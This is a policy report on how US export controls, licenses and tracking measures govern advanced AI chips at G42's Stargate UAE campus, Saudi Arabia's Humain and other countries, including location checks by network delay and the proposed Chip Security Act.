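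The partnership has continued despite the change in US rules and a war in the region. In September 2026, Smith still held the seat on G42's board and Microsoft was strengthening its work with the company, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026), another Reuters report. Microsoft had earlier planned to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. It now plans to invest more than $10 billion across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. Smith declined to break down that sum by country or project, partly for security reasons.

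Neither company has announced an end to the IGAA, but the July 2026 rule may have weakened it indirectly. If the contract sets out its own measures for guards, staff and customers, those measures still bind both companies. If it mainly requires them to follow US regulations and license conditions, it requires much less than it did before July. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the text. The companies might also be able to agree to relax the terms without telling the public.

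G42's ownership may also change. In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A sale might help G42 keep its license-free approval, which expires in April 2027, because BIS wants G42 to become a US company and Microsoft's minority stake evidently does not make it one.

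## Who owns and operates Stargate UAE?

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The American operators can decide what runs on the machines and who administers them, but the UAE controls the land, the electricity supply and the police. G42 also buys advanced chips for itself and protects them with its own security system, which is now most likely voluntary. G42 may need American owners if it is to continue buying these chips without a license.

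### Who controls each part of the site

Under the division of work set at the May 2025 launch, G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Cisco would provide security technology, according to Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, is the developer. In October 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE progress* reported that G42 expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026 and the full gigawatt within three years. Khazna later finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts and began commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

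Stargate would take up a fifth of the planned 5-gigawatt campus. G42 is also to build the rest and operate it "in partnership with several US companies," according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The department also said the campus would serve only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. In September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to become tenants, and Google was the furthest along, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025). G42 also wanted AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm to supply some of the chips.

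It is less clear who owns the chips. In January 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the first chip deliveries would bring Stargate's initial 200 megawatts online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has spoken of clusters in the UAE "used and owned by G42." G42 therefore probably owns some of the chips in Stargate, even though American companies are to operate it. Oracle and other American companies have received their own export approvals and may own the rest.

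| Part of the site | Who controls it | Government authority |
|---|---|---|
| Land, grid connection and permits | Emirati authorities, whoever holds title to the land | UAE |
| Buildings and cooling | G42, through Khazna | UAE |
| Chips | Probably G42 for some and American companies for others | The US restricts export and resale; the UAE could physically seize them |
| Operation of the machines | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate; G42 and American companies elsewhere on the campus | The US over the American companies; the UAE over anyone working on site |
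| Use of the computing power | American cloud companies, approved cloud providers and their customers | The US through export controls; the UAE through its own laws |

The US has authority over the chips and the American companies even when they are abroad. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American technology companies to hand over customer data subpoenaed in a criminal investigation even when they store it abroad, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) explained. The UAE has authority over whatever is physically in the country, including an American company's servers and staff. The two governments could therefore give Oracle contradictory orders about the same server, and only the UAE has police nearby to enforce its order.

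### What an American operator can and cannot prevent

"US-operated" can describe different arrangements. An operator with full control issues every administrator account, approves every customer, installs the software and assigns work to the machines. An American company that only advises G42, or rents part of a building, controls much less. The launch terms for Stargate point to full control, but the department's description of the wider campus could mean full or limited control.

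Unauthorized workloads are difficult to hide from an operator with full control. If a G42 manager tried to rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory would need accounts, and the operator would see thousands of busy chips with no approved customer. The operator could also find a hidden administrator by comparing the people who can log in with the people it has authorized. Both checks depend on the operator controlling the servers' management network, through which technicians can restart machines or replace their software. If the landlord's technicians also had access to that network, they could get around some of these checks.

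An American operator cannot stop the UAE from using its ordinary powers as a government. The UAE could cut the site's electricity, cancel American engineers' visas or send police into the building. It could also apply milder pressure, such as by slowing visa approvals during a dispute. The operator might be able to remotely lock the machines or erase the model weights. That would protect the software, but the UAE would still have the chips and the operator would have lost the use of the site.

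In its 2025 VEU guidelines, which it never enforced, BIS called for procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips" but did not explain how a company could resist a government. In practice a company could only make the chips less useful to whoever took them. The UAE's strongest reason not to seize a site is that it would probably lose access to future American chips, regardless of who operates the machines.

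### The May 2025 framework

The United States and the UAE agreed on the campus as part of the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The partnership allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 20% going directly to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. That would give G42 up to 100,000 chips a year and American operators up to 400,000.

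Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, with a 100-megawatt data center. At that ratio, Stargate's full gigawatt would hold about 350,000 chips, fewer than a single year's quota. G42's share alone would fill almost 300 megawatts a year.

The split was meant to keep most of the computing power with companies that Washington could regulate directly. It did not limit the total that would accumulate in the UAE over several years or specify how to guard the chips. It also appears to have been a political understanding rather than a legal limit. BIS described its July 2026 rule as consistent with the framework, but the rule, as published in the Federal Register, sets no annual quota or share for G42. Approved buyers can now import as many chips as they can obtain.

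The UAE also agreed to match its spending on AI infrastructure in the region with spending in the United States. This economic condition may discourage the UAE from interfering with American sites, since it puts more Emirati assets within reach of US courts and sanctions, but it does not directly secure servers in Abu Dhabi.

### The licenses of October and November 2025

Shipments under the framework still needed licenses from BIS. In October 2025 the US government approved exports worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle, Semafor reported, citing Bloomberg. The approval came after the UAE agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States. G42 had obtained licenses for Nvidia chips under the Biden administration, but its applications for the newest ones were still pending.

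On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). G42's authorization was about a third of its reported annual share under the framework. It would fill only half of Stargate's first 200 megawatts, so the rest would need chips licensed to American companies or later deliveries to G42.

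The department attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements." It is unclear which measures BIS required and which G42 offered. The first chips reached the UAE in May 2026 and the requirements most likely lapsed on July 10, so they would have covered chips in the country for little more than two months.

The approval is weak evidence that the department found G42's sites secure, because it was also weighing other interests. The department reportedly authorized sales only after pressing the UAE to honor its investment pledges. Critics also point out that before the chip approvals, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. When Democrats raised the purchase at a congressional hearing in February 2026, Helberg denied that it had bought the UAE access to chips. TNW noted that there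 had been no finding of improper conduct.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 calls its set of controls for US-origin chips the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). When it announced its November 2025 license, G42 said the RTE would govern the new chips and had been "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines. It is unclear which guidelines G42 meant, since BIS was not enforcing the detailed ones it had issued that January.

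The US State Department called the RTE "already operational" after a joint meeting of the two governments in March 2026. The National (2026) quoted the department's statement that both sides regard it as a "gold-standard framework," and the statement also mentioned G42's efforts to improve it. Both governments want the partnership to succeed, so their praise can't replace an independent audit.

G42 lists four groups of controls in the RTE. Semafor's account of the company's data centers does not use that name but adds details that fit the list:

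- **Access control.** G42 restricts both who can enter the rooms and who can log in to the machines. Someone with a stolen password should therefore be unable to touch a server, and a technician with a door pass should be unable to read its data.
- **Screening.** G42 vets customers, workers and visitors. It does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites.
- **Monitoring and logging.** G42 records activity throughout its data centers and looks for anomalies as they occur. A change in computing load, for example, might suggest that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. The load does not reveal who the customer really is, so this control depends on good screening.
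- **Segregation.** G42 keeps the computing equipment physically separate from the security cameras and the cooling systems. Intruders who break into a camera or a cooling controller then have no direct path to the servers. They could still shut down the cooling, which would stop the machines without exposing any data.

G42 also encrypts its computing systems to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, and uses only hardware from Western countries to avoid Chinese back doors. Most of these measures address diversion, remote access and theft, and none would limit what the Emirati government could order G42 to do.

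G42 says that its controls follow the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalog of security controls. That is a looser commitment than BIS's 2025 VEU guidelines, which would have required an accredited outside assessor to certify compliance every year and the operator to make the result available to the government. G42's announcement does not mention such a certificate.

The license conditions most likely no longer apply, so the RTE is now mainly a company promise, though the unpublished Microsoft contract may require parts of it. G42 still has a strong commercial reason to keep the RTE running, because it will soon need BIS to renew its approval.

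### The Assurance Compute Framework

On February 23, 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a further layer, the Assurance Compute Framework (date inferred from The National, 2026, which reported the announcement that week). The RTE mostly controls access, while the new framework would give American officials evidence of where the chips are and how they are being used.

Its main element is a "common operating picture," a continuously updated view of each chip's location, who controls it and whether its use is authorized. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track work on its clusters down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. G42 has not explained how token records would reveal a customer's identity. A log could prove that a cluster produced a billion tokens for an account without showing that the account belonged to a front company.

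Accounts of the system's progress differ. G42 had already described its November 2025 license as building on "a common operating picture," though it may have meant only a shared understanding between the two governments. In late February Helberg told Congress that G42 had agreed to build the system. He called it voluntary, and no known rule requires G42 to finish it. After the March meeting the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a page updated since July, describes a pilot but also claims that the system tracks every token and workload. The safest reading is that G42 is testing parts of the system but has not deployed it across its clusters.

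### What BIS once asked about ownership

Technical controls are less reassuring if the company running them answers to a hostile government. The 2025 VEU guidelines therefore contained an ownership test, mainly in three paragraphs. BIS most likely removed the guidelines in November 2026.

Paragraph 2 required the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries to have no ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence end users. BIS uses those terms in its controls on China and several other countries. But the paragraph does not specify a country, so BIS might have had to decide whether it also covered Emirati forces. That question would have been awkward for G42 because of Sheikh Tahnoun's government role.

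Paragraph 3 required the operator to follow US limits on investing in sensitive Chinese technology as if it were a US company, and to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The operator also had to tell BIS about joint ventures with such companies and about most stakes they held in it or debts it owed them.

Paragraph 13 barred foreign ownership, control or influence connected to those countries. BIS would have taken its criteria from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. It would also have considered the operator's finances, its record on technology transfer, and any counterintelligence concerns about its owners and managers. Because the test covered owners and parent companies, G42 could not have passed simply by moving its Chinese investments to another of Sheikh Tahnoun's companies.

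Under this test, an Emirati company could stay Emirati as long as China and other D:5 countries had no hold over it. The July 2026 rule instead calls for G42 to become American, and it does not address Chinese influence on the company.

### G42's plan to become a US company

BIS wants G42 and Core42 to become "U.S. companies" before their approval expires in April 2027, but it has not defined the term. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets it as a requirement to be headquartered in the United States. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will also own most of G42. The difference matters because Sheikh Tahnoun could still own a company incorporated and headquartered in the United States.

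Bloomberg reported in September 2026, according to TNW, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Fortune (2023) identified Sheikh Tahnoun as G42's controlling shareholder. Its other investors include Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake.

Buyers of a majority stake in G42 would normally gain control of its board, and through the board, control of Core42 and Khazna. They might not gain control if the current owners kept special voting rights or a veto over important decisions. G42 could instead transfer only its chips and customer contracts to a new American company and leave the buildings in Emirati hands.

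American ownership could improve G42's position under export law, but BIS would first have to amend the approved-entity list. If BIS moved G42 into the list's American group, Khazna too could receive chips without a license, and G42 could obtain other controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception. TNW argues that ownership is the only arrangement G42 would not need to renew. American ownership would probably remove the expiry date, but BIS could still take an American company off the list.

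The change would also give US courts and regulators more direct authority over the company and its executives. US authorities could subpoena its records and impose penalties without Emirati cooperation. Abu Dhabi may be uncomfortable with this, because an American G42 would be more exposed to the CLOUD Act. Semafor traces G42's secure systems partly to Emirati unease about that law.

Conversion would not turn the RTE into a legal duty or move the site out of Emirati jurisdiction.

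By early December 2026, four months before its approval expires, G42 had not visibly completed any of these steps, and no sale or new American parent company had become public. When BIS published the July rule, G42 welcomed the approval without mentioning a plan to become American. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the company had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment. According to AGBI, G42 had also explored raising billions of dollars from outside investors. That would make it American-owned only if Americans ended up with a majority.

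## What conditions apply in Saudi Arabia and other countries?

Outside the UAE, security conditions depend mainly on the chips' destination and where the buyer is headquartered, not on how well a particular site is guarded. Saudi Arabia's Humain needs export licenses and must meet conditions that BIS has not published. A Norwegian company can buy the same chips without a license or conditions. In Malaysia, a local operator has needed a license since November 2026, while an American operator generally does not.

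### Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s to Humain, with the same "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that applied to G42. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements," which suggests that the details were still unsettled. The department also promised continuous monitoring but did not describe any inspections or say how often Humain must report.

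In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the requirements. He wanted public standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing technology leaks to restricted countries, partly so that companies would know what to build. BIS had already published such standards in its 2025 VEU guidelines, so fear of helping attackers does not fully explain the secrecy.

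Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security, five months before G42's first chips reached the UAE. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Humain was also running AMD's MI355X chips for customers "in the Kingdom and beyond." It is unclear whether the AMD chips count toward the 35,000, or whether Humain's license conditions limit which foreign customers it may serve.

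Humain's plans go far beyond what the department approved in 2025:

- **Nvidia purchases.** On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The approval covers about 6% of that number.
- **The xAI project.** Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center that his company xAI would develop with Humain. At Just Security's ratio of 35,000 Blackwell chips to 100 megawatts, it would hold about 175,000 chips, or five times the approved number.
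- **The October 2026 expansion.** Humain and Nvidia plan to install about 27,000 GPUs drawing up to 84 megawatts. Hancock reported that the work would start in late 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The October expansion might fit within the 2025 approval if Humain has used little of it and the new GPUs are no more powerful than GB300s. The other two plans would need further licenses.

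Saudi Arabia still needed those licenses in late 2026. The July rule exempted only buyers in the UAE, and the November rule restored the formal license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. Humain's conditions therefore remain in force, although the UAE's most likely lapsed, and BIS can set new ones whenever Humain wants more chips. Humain is also preparing to go public, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), but that would not remove the license requirement, which depends on the chips' destination.

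Whether a company needs a license for advanced chips can depend on the destination. As an approved company, xAI can receive them in Abu Dhabi without a license, but it would need one for the same chips in Saudi Arabia.

In the Federal Register, BIS justified favoring the UAE by citing the country's military and commercial ties with the United States, its help in the war with Iran, and its export control system. A good export control system makes diversion less likely, but it does not show whether a data center vets its technicians or encrypts model weights. Just Security doubted that Washington could keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia for long, and expected the Saudis to seek similar treatment.

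### Qatar and its neighbors

Like Saudi Arabia, Qatar is in country group D, so advanced chips sent there need a license. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups, still had both countries, Kuwait and Oman in group D after the UAE had left it. The UAE was the first Arab country to join group A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). No terms for a Qatari site are public.

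Microsoft, which plans to invest in Qatar and Kuwait as well as the UAE, would need a license to install advanced chips in Doha but not in Abu Dhabi. It might guard both sites the same way, but only the Doha license would let BIS require particular measures.

These country groups are much older than the controls on AI chips. BIS's 2011 list already placed all four countries in D:3 and D:4. The grouping may roughly indicate how far Washington trusts a government, but BIS did not design it to measure data center security.

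### Norway and other close allies

Norway is in Country Group A:5 and not in Group D, so a Norwegian operator can generally buy advanced chips without a license, unlike an unlisted operator in the UAE. It could order 35,000 GB300s, the most Humain's approval allows, without giving BIS a security plan or regular reports. The same is true of operators in Japan and the United Kingdom.

There is a reasonable case for placing lighter security conditions on close allies, which enforce their own export controls and are less likely than most governments to seize an American company's servers. The case is weaker where the risk is theft of model weights, because a technician could copy them as easily in Oslo as in Riyadh. A US export license does not require strong protection in Norway, though Norwegian law or a customer's contract may.

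Norwegian operators must still follow US limits on reexports and remote access, but those limits do not cover how an operator guards its building.

### Malaysia and the other diversion-risk countries

Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia, which is not in group D, could also get advanced chips without a license. BIS now requires licenses there and in the four other countries that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged to be diversion risks, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

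This decision responded to a danger, but BIS applied it to whole countries, so a careful operator in Malaysia needs a license just as a careless one does.

BIS made an exception for qualifying companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Morrison Foerster noted that the exporter must report these transactions. The reports should help BIS learn where the chips went, but they do not replace conditions on guards, staff or customers.

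The exception makes some sense as a measure against diversion, because US authorities can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the exception could also give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand, while other operators face tighter controls and possibly higher costs.

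Malaysian operators that need licenses may now face security conditions like those in the Gulf. The license requirement is only weeks old, and no terms for any particular Malaysian site are public. These operators could probably apply to the Data Center VEU program instead, but they would have to submit a detailed security plan.

### Companies headquartered in China

BIS applies the license requirement based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by building its data center in Malaysia or Norway. A subsidiary registered in Malaysia would still need a license if its ultimate parent were in Shenzhen, even if it employed only Malaysians and ran an exceptionally secure site.

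Chinese AI companies nevertheless bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*. One unnamed source thought the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands, though that estimate is uncertain. The report described the purchases as legal, which BIS disputes. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS presented the license requirement as one that had applied since 2023, not as a new rule closing a loophole.

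BIS is also unlikely to grant these licenses. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review policy for certain chips going to China itself but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies' sites elsewhere, so BIS normally refuses those applications. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting some chips for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia, even though US officials could inspect the Malaysian site more easily.

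The headquarters test depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are based, so a Chinese investor with a small minority stake would not normally make a Malaysian operator count as Chinese. The test also does not cover Chinese companies that rent someone else's chips. BIS left those rentals to the November remote-access rule.

The remote-access rule applies in every country, including Norway. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers US-origin chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value. BIS does not control many other foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts.

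Operators may also be unsure whether BIS considers their older rental deals with Chinese companies lawful. In the November rule, BIS included statements about the legal status of data centers that had already served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster called these statements "significant but contestable."

### What two wider programs add

The United States also promotes AI exports and cooperation through two wider programs, neither of which replaces an export license.

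President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Under the order, each package must comply with US export controls and include measures to secure its AI models and systems, but the order does not specify them.

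A package for Saudi Arabia would still need a license. The program could make more of a difference in Norway, where it might lead to security commitments that no license requires. But those commitments would apply only to companies that sought the government's support.

Pax Silica is a partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. Its members sign a political declaration with a general aim of protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure from countries of concern. The declaration does not set rules for a data center's guards, staff or customers.

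Joining Pax Silica does not exempt a country from license requirements either. Qatar joined in January 2026 but was still in group D that August. Singapore was among the first participants, yet BIS named it a diversion risk less than a year later.

### Conditions by country in December 2026

| Country or buyer | License needed for advanced chips? | Known security terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
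| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements"; in force, but BIS has not published the details | Commerce Department; Morrison Foerster |
| Qatar | Yes | None public | BIS; Morrison Foerster |
| Norway | Generally no | None from export licenses; the remote-access rule is in force | BIS; Morrison Foerster |
| Malaysia | Yes, except for qualifying US-headquartered companies | None public for licensed sites; exporters must report transactions under the US exception | Morrison Foerster |
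| Companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, at sites anywhere outside the US | Yes | No standard site terms; BIS presumes denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China | BIS guidance; BIS review policy |

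## How are the chips tracked, and who checks?

Approved buyers in the UAE still may not divert advanced chips, but BIS no longer requires them to report how many they hold or to admit inspectors. Tracking there now depends mainly on the operators and on software from Nvidia. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's license requires it to report to the US government, but BIS has not published the reporting terms. No public smuggling case has involved a large Gulf campus, but most of the newest chips there arrived recently, so this is weak evidence that none have been diverted.

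### Custody from factory to disposal

The 2025 VEU guidelines contain the fullest public account of how BIS wanted operators to track chips. BIS never enforced them and most likely removed them in November 2026. If they had applied to a GB300 bound for Abu Dhabi, the operator would have had duties at every stage of the chip's life.

The operator and the supplier would first have written a shipment security plan. BIS wanted them to use vetted shipping companies, protect the cargo against theft and tampering, and keep a chain of custody, a record of who held the chips at each handover. On arrival, the operator had to inspect and inventory the delivery. It had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS, which is a long time given that a stolen server could reach China in a day or two.

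After installation, the operator would have included the chip in a count sent to BIS every February 1 and August 1. The count would have listed each facility separately and included the operator's parent companies and subsidiaries, so G42 could not have removed chips from the record by moving them to Khazna. BIS could have compared the count with suppliers' sales. If Nvidia had shipped 10,000 chips to a site and the operator had reported only 9,500, the operator would have had to explain the other 500.

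Some explanations for missing chips would have been hard to check. Chips in a large cluster fail regularly, and the count had a category for chips lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. An operator with 100,000 chips could have diverted 1,000 and recorded that 1% had failed. BIS therefore required a verifiable procedure for wiping and disposing of old chips. It did not specify a method or require operators to destroy the chips, which would have been the surest way to close this gap.

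The operator also needed BIS's permission to transfer the chip to a company located or headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to anyone working for a blacklisted organization. A company with a universal authorization had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Operators had to keep their records for five years and tell BIS if they failed to meet any requirement.

Operators also had to install software and hardware that would "detect and defeat tampering." Tracking is little help against seizure, since an operator might know exactly where the seized chips were and still be unable to get them back.

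### Locating a chip by network delay

A count is only as reliable as the person who does the counting. Location software provides a check from a distance, based on how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and the reply has to return, so a reply that arrives after *r* milliseconds has come from at most half of 200 × *r* km away:

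**maximum distance = 100 × *r* km**

If a trusted server in Abu Dhabi sends a message to a chip that is supposed to be on the campus and receives a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 km of the server. It cannot be in China, because the nearest part of China is about 2,400 km away and a reply from there would take at least 24 milliseconds. But it could be in a warehouse in Dubai, about 120 km away.

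A slow reply proves much less. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes part of western China, or it could still be in Abu Dhabi on a congested network. The method can therefore rule out that a chip has reached China, but cannot confirm it.

Cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment adds delay, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

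The method fails if something other than the chip sends the reply. A smuggler could leave a computer in Abu Dhabi that answers on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the chip must sign each reply with a secret key that nobody can extract from it. The smuggler could still forward each message to Shenzhen for signing, but the trip of about 6,000 km each way would add a detectable delay of at least 60 milliseconds.

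A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The lack of a response would be a warning, but broken chips and chips on isolated networks don't respond either, so someone would have to visit the site to find out why. No location check would catch a barred customer using chips remotely.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a partial version of such a system. Operators install a program on their servers that sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia planned to estimate a chip's location partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

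The service also checks daily, or on demand, whether anyone has altered a GPU. The GPU measures its own configuration and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device, and Nvidia compares the result with the values it expects. In its technical description, Nvidia presents the signature as proof that a GPU is genuine and unmodified, but does not explain whether or how it ties the signature to a location.

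These signed checks work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Operators can monitor H100s and H200s, but without the signed checks, and the service does not support the older A100s. Microsoft had all three older types in the UAE by November 2025, so the software would be of limited use for those chips.

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service. It said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking or kill switches, and that the software could read data but not change how a GPU works. Nvidia therefore could not use the software to disable a stolen chip.

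On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS auditors. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over chip smuggling. Bloomberg described the change as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

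The requirement is company policy, not law, and it leaves large gaps in the Gulf. It does not apply to American operators such as Microsoft and Oracle, or to the AMD chips that Humain runs. It probably covers Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, but might stop doing so if G42 becomes a US company, as BIS wants. Fleet Intelligence monitors just over 100,000 GPUs worldwide, less than a third of the number that Stargate UAE could hold.

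G42 has promised its own tracking system, but it appears to be still testing it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a mechanism that shows whether they have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report reposted by Senator Banks' office, said that the Senate's annual defense bill would include the act. Congress was still negotiating the defense bill in mid-November, and the Chip Security Act had not become law by early December.

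The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options. An attestation is little more than a signed promise. A signal from the chip gives BIS much stronger evidence because it does not depend entirely on the operator's word.

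*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out another weakness. The bill refers to "periodic" audits, which might let an operator prepare or move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the practical objection is sound.

The industry is divided over the bill's tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account. In June, some companies wrote in support of the bill and disputed that it would hurt American sales, according to the news report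 *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without location checks, BIS has to choose between broad export restrictions and more smuggling. In Malaysia, for example, reliable tracking could let a careful operator distinguish itself from less careful ones, which the November license requirement does not do.

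The bill could matter even more in Abu Dhabi. The passage Rehman quotes covers chips exported to any foreign country and does not mention licenses. If Congress keeps that wording, approved buyers in the UAE would probably have to accept some form of tracking again, at least for new shipments.

### What is known about diversion

Nvidia's chips are known to be smuggled, but the scale is uncertain. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. By comparison, Humain planned in 2025 to spend about $10 billion on AMD equipment for 500 megawatts of computing. At that price, the alleged $2.5 billion would equip about 125 megawatts, more than half of Stargate UAE's first stage.

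Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought chips from Nvidia. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also acknowledged that no company could stop smuggling alone.

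*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that the hearing did not establish how many chips had reached China or how they got there. Chips that Chinese companies reportedly bought through foreign subsidiaries are a separate matter, because those companies could use them abroad without smuggling them into China.

The publicly known concerns center on Southeast Asia. In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but he did not name a Gulf country (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

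The lack of a Gulf case is only mildly reassuring, because Humain and G42 have had their newest chips for about a year or less. BIS also does not publish operators' reports, so a small loss could have happened without the public knowing.

### Why a rack is harder to steal than a server

There are better reasons to think diverting chips from a large campus would be difficult. A server with eight H100s fits in a crate, and a trading company can resell it several times before anyone asks where it is. But Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72 GPUs, which weigh more than a ton each and need liquid cooling and a heavy power supply. Thieves would need lifting equipment, a truck and a buyer with a suitable building. They could take a rack apart, but that would require skilled work inside a guarded hall and leave an obvious gap in the row.

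The loss would also disrupt the cluster's work, since software assigns jobs to each chip and customers pay for the chips by the hour. If 72 GPUs stopped responding, technicians would investigate within hours, whether or not they suspected theft. At an American-operated site, the landlord would have to deceive the operator as well as BIS.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that fears of diversion from the UAE were overplayed for a similar reason: American cloud companies would operate or rent most of the chips. They strongly favored the Gulf deals, but this argument is plausible. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that preventing diversion required only sending someone to count the server racks. Humain's 35,000 GB300s would fill about 490 racks, which one person could count in a morning.

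That count would confirm only that the cabinets were there. An inspector would have to open some of them, or query the chips for their identifiers, to be sure that nobody had removed the GPUs.

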